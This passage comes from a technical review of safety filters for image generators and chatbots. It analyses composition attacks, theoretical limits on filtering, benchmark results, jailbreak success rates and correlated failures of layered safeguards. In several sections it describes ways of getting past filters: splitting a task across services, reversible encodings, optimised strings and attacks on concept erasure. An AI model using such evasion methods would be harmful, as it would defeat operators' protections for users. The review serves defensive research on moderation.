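The same problem arises when a user posts several harmless pictures that have a harmful meaning together. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of the unsafe sets. GPT-5.4 caught 59% in one set-up and 76% in another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 86%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but wrongly flagged about a third of the safe sets, which would be a serious drawback on a site where most posts are harmless.

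Image generators can also create the forbidden combination themselves. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tests them with about 20,000 prompts built from 51 pairs of concepts, each harmless alone, much like the cat and the otter. The prompts can name both concepts openly, because a filter that checks for one concept at a time finds nothing to block. The paper argues that better generators may be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions closely enough to draw both concepts in the right relation. *UniSAFE* (2026) includes cases in which a user supplies two harmless pictures and a neutral instruction to merge them. One service then receives every part and produces the result, unlike in a composition attack across two companies' models.

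## What a filter that sees one component can detect

When a user combines a permitted image of a cat with a permitted image of an otter at home, no filter has made a mistake, so more training on the same inputs would not help.

Let z be the whole interaction, consisting of the prompts, the pictures, the models and what the user does with the result. A single-component filter receives only one part of z, the view v, which is either the prompt or the finished picture.

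1. A filter's verdict depends only on v.
2. Whether an interaction is harmful depends on z.
3. There are two interactions, z₁ and z₂, that have the same v, but only z₁ is harmful.

The filter has to give z₁ and z₂ the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. If the filter blocks the view they share with probability q, it misses z₁ with probability 1 − q and wrongly blocks z₂ with probability q, and these two error probabilities always add up to 1.

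### The lowest error a filter can reach

Let P(harm | v) be the share of interactions with view v that are harmful. The best policy for each view is to go with the majority, so the lowest possible error rate is the average over all views of

min( P(harm | v), 1 − P(harm | v) )

with common views counting for more than rare ones. Statisticians call this the Bayes error.

Suppose 1,000 users send the same request for a picture of an otter in an orange scarf, and 30 of them (3%) plan to paste the picture next to a cat, which the filter is meant to prevent. A filter that passes every request makes 30 errors, and one that blocks every request makes 970. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 3%, and the filter that achieves it passes every request, including those 30. Blocking every request makes sense only if the operator considers a missed case more than 32 times as bad as a false alarm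 (970 / 30).

A low average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 75% of requests are plainly harmless, 5% are plainly harmful, and the other 20% look like the otter request. The lowest possible error rate is 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.6%, so the best filter is 99.4% accurate. But only 5.6% of requests are harmful, and the filter misses more than a tenth of those.

More examples of the same kind can bring a filter's errors closer to this minimum but not below it. Letting the filter see other components as well can lower the minimum. Suppose 27 of the 30 users and 13 of the other 970 had just asked the same service for a cat with open arms. A filter that saw both requests and blocked those 40 users would make 16 errors instead of 30.

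### Where the premises hold

By definition, a single-component filter returns one verdict for one input, even if it has learned from millions of earlier cases. Commercial services can often check several components together. OpenAI, for example, analyzes prompts and input images in combination, which uses more information than a check on either alone.

Operators partly decide whether harm depends on more than v. If an operator bans all pictures of otters, only the finished picture matters, and an output filter receives all of it. A ban on otters only when they end up next to cats also depends on something outside the finished picture.

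The error formula doesn't require two interactions to have exactly the same view, which may seem unlikely when prompts run to 60 words. Even a prompt that nobody has sent before can leave it uncertain whether the interaction is harmful, and that uncertainty counts towards the minimum error.

The argument proves that a filter makes at least one error, but that could be one error in ten million interactions. How much this matters depends on how often harmful and harmless interactions look alike to the filter, and only measurement can establish that.

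### What the finished picture reveals

The argument does not apply to output filters when the rule is a ban on depicting something, and these are the cases companies care about most. If a picture shows Mario, the evidence is in the picture however the user worded the prompt. The filter has the information it needs, so every miss is a mistake that a better filter could avoid.

Some pictures, however, are harmful only because of their context or later use. The same image of a realistic café receipt could be a prop for a student film or false evidence for an expense claim. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) studies pictures of this general kind, which look benign but present false claims as credible evidence. An operator could ban all realistic receipts, but that is the same policy as blocking all 1,000 otter requests, and it would mostly hurt film students.

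*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of output filters on such material. FVH stands for functional visual harm, which is harm from what a picture enables rather than what it depicts. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medicines. The benchmark has 669 prompts covering ten risk areas and five harmful functions: helping someone carry out a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, simulating an app or website, imitating an authority, and making a harmful message persuasive.

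Zhu and colleagues sent the prompts to 11 image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. The strictest, GPT Image 2, refused 5.38%. Three AI models rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how fully it realised the harmful purpose, and the average rating was 4.46. Their ratings agreed closely with people's on a sample of 300 pictures. Generators that followed prompts more accurately also produced more harmful pictures, so this problem may grow as generators improve.

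The low refusal rates can't be due to missing information. Five people had reviewed each prompt, and at least four had to agree that it specified a clear harmful objective.

To test output filters, the researchers used 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same types, such as posters and documents.

| Detector | Input | Harmful pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
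| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and prompt | 43.0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a general policy | Picture | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | Picture | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with separate questions | Picture | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions | Picture | 90.8% |

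In the last two rows, the model answers separate questions for each harmful function. It checks whether the picture has relevant content, whether that content is substantively harmful, whether the visual presentation supports the harm, and whether anything in the picture neutralises it. Asking these questions raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 49.8% to 80.4% on the same pictures, so most of the evidence that the dedicated detectors missed was in the pictures.

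Adding the prompt nearly tripled Llama Guard 4's rate, probably because the prompts state their harmful purpose more openly than the pictures do. The pictures themselves seem to show harm, since other detectors found far more of it without the prompt.

The method would probably achieve less than 90.8% on other material. Zhu and colleagues wrote the questions around the five functions that define their benchmark, and GPT-5.4 had also helped write the prompts. The method flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, but the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5% with a sample of that size.

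*FVH-Bench* also can't show how often a filter lacks the information it needs. That would take pictures like the café receipt, which belong in both the harmful and the harmless set because their harm depends on their use, and the benchmark has no pictures in both sets. It does show that today's filters misread many pictures that a better filter could catch. The argument that output filters have an absolute limit rests on reasoning from the receipt example, and nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are.

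### Missing and misread evidence

A rough test for telling the two kinds of failure apart is whether a careful expert, given exactly what the filter received and plenty of time, can tell that the interaction is harmful. If the expert can, the filter misread the evidence. If not, the evidence was probably missing. For example, the 1,571 optical illusions in *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) conceal hateful messages that are difficult for a filter to detect, but a person who finds the message needs only the picture.

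| Case | Evidence in the prompt | Evidence in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Description attack on a ban on otters | Clues, whose effect depends on the generator | The otter itself |
| Cat and otter drawn separately and joined later | None, if the prompt mentions only one half | None, because each picture shows one permitted half |
| Receipt for a false expense claim | None, unless the user states the purpose | None, if the receipt looks ordinary |

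An output filter that passes a description attack has misclassified an output that contained the evidence of harm. Improving either filter separately does not help against a composition attack, or with the pairs of language models that Jones and colleagues tested in cases where the stronger model received only the harmless part of a task.

Some failures occur because the filter has no rule for the content. A nudity detector, for example, passes a picture of Mario, and the operator can fix this by adding a rule about him.

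### Why a prompt filter has to predict the picture

A prompt filter that enforces a ban on what pictures show must predict the picture from the prompt. That picture depends on what the generator has learned as well as on the words. "Videogame, plumber" makes most generators draw Mario, but a generator that had never trained on pictures of Mario would have to draw some other plumber. A prompt filter that works for one generator may therefore fail when an operator reuses it with another, or when the developer retrains the original generator.

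The starting noise adds uncertainty that no prompt filter can remove. Suppose a prompt produces a forbidden character in 40 out of 100 attempts. A prompt filter that passes every attempt makes 40 errors, and one that blocks every attempt makes 60. The operator could block every prompt with more than, say, a 10% chance of producing the character. That chance depends only on the prompt and the generator, so a filter could learn to estimate it from pictures the generator has already made. The operator would need new training data after each major update to the generator, and would have to accept losing the 60 harmless pictures.

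Prompts can also lead to harmful pictures without any attack. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research on "harm amplification", in which a generator adds harmful content that a seemingly safe prompt didn't mention. Even a filter that interpreted such a prompt perfectly would have no basis for blocking it without information about the generator.

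Prompts often contain useful clues about what a generator will draw, as He et al. found with detailed character descriptions. When a prompt is vaguer, the surest way to find out is to run the generator, and an output filter can then examine the image.

### What theory says about filters

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) derive theoretical limits, from stated assumptions, on language-model filters that check one text at a time. They point out that any complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. A useful model must be free to produce the simple parts, because harmless texts contain them too. A user can therefore obtain the parts in separate conversations and assemble a forbidden result without the filter ever receiving the structure.

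This result assumes that the user knows the structure and which parts to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the attack pointless. For example, a user could spell out a forbidden text by asking a model for single letters, but only if they already knew the text. The practical danger depends on how much of the difficult work is in the permitted parts, which has to be measured case by case.

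They also prove a stronger result about output filters that classify answers by meaning. If a model can rewrite its answers in any reversible code a user specifies, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo, then any answer could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing. This is a worst case, because the models of 2023 often made mistakes when following such instructions, and an attacker would rarely know a code that turns a forbidden text into an ordinary-looking one.

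For prompts that contain programs, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real systems, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the practical problem is also hard.

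The paper leaves out filters that read a model's internal values. It also says its result about reversible codes doesn't cover filters that consider prompts and outputs together, although users could still assemble permitted parts. An operator could avoid these problems by allowing only prompts and answers from an approved list, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a case that the expert test handles badly, in which the evidence is present but extracting it takes too much computation. Its main theorem is that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, such that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts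 from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Most cryptographers consider this assumption plausible, though nobody has proved it.

A second theorem covers output filters, including those that use more computation than the model. For every language model, there is a modified version and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the modified version's harmful outputs from the original model's outputs. The theorem applies when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge, which is roughly the case for a picture of Mario.

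Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that some models defeat every fast filter, not that existing models do. They accept that the model in their main proof is contrived, but reply that security flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ether in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary filter fails.

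The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model also fits image services less well than chatbots, because an operator can check a prompt with a language model far larger than the generator's text encoder. But a larger filter still can't use information that isn't in the prompt, such as the starting noise or what the user plans to do with the picture.

### How real filters have performed

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is the best-documented output filter. It compares the picture's CLIP embedding, e, with stored embeddings c₁ to c₁₇ of 17 unsafe concepts, and blocks the picture if, for any i,

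cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ

where tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The thresholds drop if the picture resembles any of three further concepts, all of them depictions of children.

Stable Diffusion's developers published the embeddings but not the words they encoded. They later explained they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit material. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two very closely. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the checker did not cover violence or gore. App developers who relied on the checker had no documentation of this gap.

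The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penelope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman". The sample is small, but the result shows that a similarity-based filter can react to an accidental association between a person and a concept.

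Newer filters are better, though the gains are uneven. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human labels on 400 generated pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of them, a classifier from the study *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. These figures don't separate missed harm from false alarms.

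Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested moderation tools on 1,500 human-labelled pictures from five open generators. Most of the pictures the tools flagged were harmful (high precision), but they missed many other harmful pictures (low recall). They were especially poor at detecting stereotypes and hateful content. People had recognised the harm by looking at the pictures, so in most misses the evidence was in the picture and the tool failed to recognise it.

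Two studies measured how often deliberate attacks succeed. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports average success rates of 29.2% and 33.3%, depending on the detector, across six systems with prompt filters. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of about 49% to 74% on four systems, with a maximum of 74.47% on an older open model, where one success in four pictures counted as a successful attack. The studies used different prompts and systems, so their figures can't be compared directly, and neither estimates how often filters fail on ordinary requests.

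### Why a second filter may add little

An operator whose filter misses 10% of harmful requests might add a second filter with the same miss rate. If the misses are independent, only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of harmful requests get past both filters. But if the second filter misses 60% of what gets past the first, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% get past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same input and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests:

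joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. In the example, 0.06 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so ρ is about 0.56. The second filter is still useful because it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 6%, but an operator who assumed independence would expect a rate of 1%.

The difference grows when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds about 18% of the time. With a 6% chance, the figure is 71%.

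A third filter may add almost nothing. Suppose the 6% arises because every filter misses the same 5.8% of harmful requests, and each independently misses about 4.4% of the rest. A third filter would then lower the joint miss rate only to just over 5.8%, whereas three fully independent filters would together miss only 0.1%. *SAGE* (2026) proves a general version of this limit and notes that filters fail together when they share training data, base models or definitions of what is forbidden. An operator who uses the same language model to check both the prompt and the picture should expect some shared failures.

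Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the independence assumption on seven safeguards for two older open language models. Their attacker searched for new prompts against each safeguard, so they compared which harmful requests got through, not which prompts. They also ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and the results of the two runs correlated at 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was present.

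The overlap therefore makes it unreliable to multiply the safeguards' individual failure rates, though it doesn't prove that they share a flaw. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, the full stack let through more attacks than the researchers had estimated from its individual layers. It also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an estimate of 60%. One safeguard, a separate classifier, provided most of the protection. It reduced the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a different attack that used a thirtieth of the computation. These results come from text jailbreaks, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for image filters.

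A prompt filter and an output filter check different data, so their misses may overlap less than those of two prompt filters. An output filter can catch the otter when the prompt describes it in a way that gets past the prompt filter. But when the cat and the otter are drawn on separate services, both filters miss the attack every time, and adding more filters that check the same prompts and outputs leaves the joint miss rate at 100%.

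## Filters and controls that use more than one component

The easiest way to give a filter more evidence is usually to include information the operator already has, such as the prompt that led to an output.

### The prompt together with the output

The best-documented joint filter protects a chatbot. Anthropic's earlier safeguards, Constitutional Classifiers, checked the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this pair. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and had the chatbot reassemble them. Others had it replace sensitive terms in its answer with innocent ones, which an answer classifier could not decode because their meanings were given in the prompt.

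Anthropic's new design replaces both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated, so the disguised terms and their key are in the same input.

Testers tried to get past each system and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the old pair's, but the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average,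 and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of it. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing. The system sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier and combines that classifier's score with the probe's.

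| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system's vulnerability rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts. Its refusal rate of 0.050% is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier version in 2025, though not the lowest in the table. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct refusals. The best probe was also tested on its own against about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, and about 1.4% succeeded. Those attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

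All these tests used text, and nobody has shown that an image service would gain as much. Adding the prompt helped Llama Guard 4 in *FVH-Bench*, but those prompts often stated their harmful purpose openly. An exchange classifier also can't detect harm that an attacker splits between services, as in the model pairs Brown and colleagues tested, because each exchange with the strong model looks harmless.

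### What each layer adds in OpenAI's image services

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much the prompt and picture checks each catch. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke violations, generated pictures from them and had a model judge each picture ten times. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing, OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

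| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures that broke the policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| All pictures that broke the policy and passed both checks | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks catch a smaller share in thinking mode, but the final result is about the same. OpenAI trained this mode to turn forbidden requests into permitted ones, which probably removes many of the easy cases before the checks run.

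The two checks seem to miss mostly different pictures. In standard mode, 3.9% of the forbidden pictures got past both checks, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. In thinking mode, the figures were 12.5% and 12.0%. This is encouraging for operators who combine a prompt filter with an output filter, although these figures exclude forbidden pictures that OpenAI's judge also missed.

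For the newer Images 2.5, OpenAI doesn't separately report how much analysing uploaded pictures and prompts together adds, but the results by category show where the whole system is weak. On the Sunburst model, the safeguards failed to stop about 0.6% of the unsafe sexual pictures and about 22% of those in a category covering violent and non-violent wrongdoing. These shares are calculated from the rates of blocked and unblocked pictures. Sexual content is often recognisable from the picture alone, while wrongdoing may depend more on the picture's purpose.

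Neither card gives a rate of wrongful refusals, so the figures for GPT-4o's image generator are still the best guide. On synthetic conversations designed to test its policies, OpenAI found that letting the chat model refuse as well cut violations from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. On prompts modelled on real use, both effects were small, with violations falling from 7.1% to 6.8% and wrongful refusals rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

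### How false alarms add up

Even a low false-positive rate matters when most requests are harmless. Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests, of which 5,000 are unsafe. Its filter catches 95% of the unsafe requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Unsafe requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,995 |
| Passed | 250 | 9,985,005 |

The filter raises about 14,700 alarms, and only 32% of them are correct. At the 0.4% rate that OpenAI measured on realistic prompts, the service would wrongly refuse about 40,000 requests, rising to about 70,000 at 0.7%.

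A slower second check on the flagged requests can remove many of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, 4,275 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain. Now 81% of the alarms are correct, but the system catches only 85.5% of the unsafe requests. An operator could offset part of that loss by making the first filter more sensitive. The extra false alarms are tolerable at that stage because they use some computation but don't cause refusals.

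Some operators deliberately accept more false alarms. OpenAI built a classifier for GPT-4o to detect photorealistic children in uploaded pictures, because at launch it did not allow users to edit pictures of them. It set the classifier to count doubtful cases as children. The classifier found 97% of the children in the test, but 20% of the pictures it labelled as showing a photorealistic child did not show one. The share of wrong labels would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where fewer pictures show children.

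### The instruction together with an uploaded picture

An image editor receives both a picture and an instruction, so it can base a safety decision on both. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deployed editors do this. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as a request to improve the image quality, three asked the editor to hide sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful.

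| Requests blocked | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Neutral instruction, safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Instruction to hide content, unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |

The wording of the instruction affected blocking far more than the picture did. With harmful instructions, each service's block rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point. The picture had some effect when the instruction was neutral, but both services still edited more than three-quarters of the unsafe pictures. They also blocked about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive content in unsafe pictures, even though those edits would reduce harm.

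The 24.2% isn't simply a detection rate, because it is debatable whether an image-editing service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, which a news editor might have good reason to request. Yang and colleagues count such refusals as desirable but acknowledge the dispute. They measured the services' decisions, not whether the edited pictures were harmful. The services also differed in what they allowed, with GPT permitting 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures and Gemini 34.8%. Both companies have released newer image models than those tested.

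Checking the instruction and the picture together can help when a user uploads a picture of a cat and asks the editor to add a forbidden otter. It adds no protection against a description attack with no uploaded picture, or when the user combines two permitted pictures on their own computer.

### Guard models for text and pictures

Operators can also add a guard model, a separate model whose only task is to judge safety. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can judge the picture alone, the picture with the request, or both with the chatbot's answer. It uses the same five-level scale for each, so an operator can see whether the risk comes from the picture, the request or the answer. The paper reports that the largest version beats the previous best by about 4% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

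Wang and colleagues labeled requests and answers for training with three existing guards: Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. The guards often disagreed, and the researchers used those disagreements to define the middle levels of the scale. This preserves doubtful cases that a majority vote would hide. But a harmful request that all three guards miss gets the safest label, so the new guard could learn their shared mistakes. People checked 4,500 of the items and judged 94.3% correct.

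*SingGuard* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing guard, reported average F1 scores over eight benchmarks of 0.743 for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 0.494 for LlavaGuard. It asked both models to judge a question, picture and answer together, although LlavaGuard is designed to judge only pictures. ShieldGemma 2's scores ranged from 0.504 on SPA-VL to 0.966 on MM-SafetyBench. Every request in MM-SafetyBench is unsafe by design, so the high score does not measure false alarms.

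A guard described as "multimodal" may also cover less than the label suggests. *ProGuard* (2025) argues that the categories and training data of guards such as Llama Guard 4 still favour text. In tests for *Multi2AV-Safety*, several guards that accept pictures received only the text when a request included a video. An operator needs to know which parts of a request reach the guard, as well as the guard's overall score.

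### Checking the prompt inside the generator

A filter can also use the generator's own representation of a prompt. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, do this with a list of forbidden concepts. For each concept c, a small trained layer gives more weight to the parts of the prompt's embeddings that relate to c. The system blocks the prompt if, for any concept,

cos(h꜀, hₚ,꜀) > t

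where h꜀ represents the concept, hₚ,꜀ represents the prompt as weighted for that concept, and t is a threshold. During training, a language model wrote pairs of similar prompts, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". The training moved the first closer to "murder" and the second further away. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining anything.

The table shows accuracy on concepts that Latent Guard was not trained on. Half of the prompts in each test were unsafe, so guessing would score 50%.

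| Filter | Concept named | Synonym used | Optimised string used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The optimised strings had no obvious connection to the concept, but they were designed to produce nearly the same embeddings as the original prompts. A filter that checks those embeddings can therefore detect strings that a word list cannot. It takes only about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts.

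Latent Guard's accuracy fell to 79.4% and 70.1% on prompts from two other collections. An error rate of 18–30% would be far too high for a service where one request in 2,000 is unsafe, unless almost all of the errors were unsafe prompts it failed to catch. Liu and colleagues tested synonyms, which are closer to the original wording than a 60-word description of a character. Latent Guard also only checks the text encoder's output, so it still has to predict what the drawing network will do.

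### Removing a concept from the generator

Concept erasure changes the generator so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. In one common method, developers train an edited network to minimise

‖ε′(e) − ε(a)‖² + ‖ε′(p) − ε(p)‖²

Here ε is the original network's noise prediction and ε′ is the edited network's. The first term makes the prompt for the erased concept, e, produce what a more general prompt, a, used to produce. The second term keeps the results for other prompts, p, unchanged. If the erased concept is Mario, e might be his name and a might be "a man".

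The first term doesn't include words like "overalls" or "red cap". If the network also learned to draw Mario from those words, it can still do so after his name stops working. Adding them to e might weaken that link but could also spoil pictures of ordinary plumbers.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, tested this on an early version of Stable Diffusion. They used an erasure method called AP to remove Mario by name, then had a vision-language model rate how closely each picture resembled him, from 0 to 100. The average was 12.7 across all prompts, but 38.1 on prompts that left out his name. Training AP on the name in many contexts lowered the overall average by about a third, to 8.6, but the average on prompts without the name by only about a ninth, to 33.8. The second drop was probably small because the added training prompts still contained the name.

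Another method, ACE, scored only 0.3 over the whole test. If a fifth of the prompts described Mario without naming him, the average score on those prompts could not have been above 1.4, so ACE seems to have removed him even when he was only described. With ACE, the model still drew other copyrighted characters well, but its ability to draw ordinary plumbers was not tested. ACE was less effective at erasing ten celebrities, scoring 29.5.

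A concept can also remain in the network after it stops appearing in normal use. When Pham and colleagues attacked the generator through its noise, the resemblance to ten erased celebrities rose from 13.6 to 39.6 with AP and from 6.1 to 14.9 with the wider training.

Other studies suggest that some concepts are harder to erase than others. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), erased artistic styles returned easily under different wording, while copyrighted content was harder to recover. It suggests that indirect prompts may describe such content poorly, so erasure may explain only part of the low recovery rate. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that erasing with reference pictures covers more of a concept but may also suppress unrelated things of similar shape or pose. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise criticises the many methods that act only on prompts related to the target. *TEA* (2026) points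 out that retraining also takes a lot of computation and can lower the quality of other pictures, while methods that intervene during generation slow every request.

### Steering the drawing network

Poppi and colleagues steered only the text encoder, but other recent work also changes the drawing network. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SafeDIG. The method gives the generator pairs of safe and harmful prompts and records how its internal values differ at several depths. A small additional network, a sparse autoencoder, represents these differences with a few features at a time. SafeDIG then estimates whether a change would be most reliable in the text encoder or at one of two stages of the drawing network.

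One of its two ways of changing the internal values a is

a′ = (1 − β)a + βâ

where â is a version that the autoencoder has adapted towards safe content, and β sets the strength. The other pushes the values away from features linked to harm.

The researchers generated ten pictures from each I2P prompt. The table gives the share of pictures that either NudeNet or Q16 flagged, and then the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture.

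| Protection | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% / 54.0% | 45.7% / 77.8% |
| SAFREE, which suppresses harmful parts of the prompt | 30.1% / 61.3% | 36.8% / 67.0% |
| An older erasure method | 23.1% / 58.5% | 35.9% / 64.8% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% / 38.0% | 25.7% / 55.4% |

SafeDIG did best on both generators. The older methods helped on Stable Diffusion but did little or made things worse on FLUX. Xue and colleagues had to adapt these methods to a type of network that most of them were not designed for, so the comparison may understate how well they can work.

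Even with SafeDIG, 38% of the prompts on FLUX produced at least one flagged picture in ten attempts. If flagged pictures had been spread randomly across prompts, the figure would be about 70%, so they were concentrated on certain prompts. A user who found such a prompt would get flagged pictures more often than average. The test didn't cover copyrighted characters. No change inside the generator can stop a composition attack, since each picture should still show a permitted cat or otter.

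### A whole session

An operator has to look beyond one exchange to connect a request for a cat with a later request for an otter. OpenAI does this for biological risks. AI models and human reviewers search conversations for signs of misuse, using the image monitor's results as part of the evidence, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The Images 2.0 card says this review happens offline. The review can therefore stop an account from making more pictures but may come too late to block the first ones.

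The card doesn't report how much misuse the review finds or how many suspensions are mistaken. False alarms could be a problem, as they were for the most sensitive model in the test of pictures posted together. Reviewing sessions requires the operator to keep and examine conversations that are mostly innocent. A user can avoid the review by opening a second account or using another company's service.

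### Several services

Even when the models belong to different companies, each company can test its own model in combination with others, as Jones and colleagues recommend. The number of combinations grows quickly, because 20 models form 190 pairs and a 21st adds 20 more. Before publishing a weak model's weights, a developer could start by testing it with the strongest models available. However, the stronger models' developers could not use the results to decide which harmless requests to refuse.

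Labels on pictures can carry some evidence from one service to another. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to pictures from its image generator. With Images 2.5 it also began using SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. An accountant who found a label on the café receipt would know that a model had made the picture, even if the receipt looked perfect. But a label doesn't show what the picture is for. The permitted cat, the permitted otter and a student's film prop would all have correct labels. The absence of a label doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph, because not every generator adds one.

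Services already share information about known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI checks uploads for matches with known material using Safer, a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and bans the accounts. This works because the material is illegal whatever the user intends, and because a service can compare an upload with known files without telling competitors about its other users. Matching can't recognise new pictures, so OpenAI uses a separate classifier for those.

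Stopping a composition attack would require much more intrusive sharing. To connect a cat from one company with an otter from another, the companies would have to exchange prompts or pictures and know that both accounts belonged to the same person. Nearly all the people in those records would have done nothing wrong. In the example with 10 million requests, a company that reported every flagged user would report about two innocent people for each guilty one, assuming one request per person. If other companies then closed those users' accounts, a single false alarm could lock someone out of every major service.

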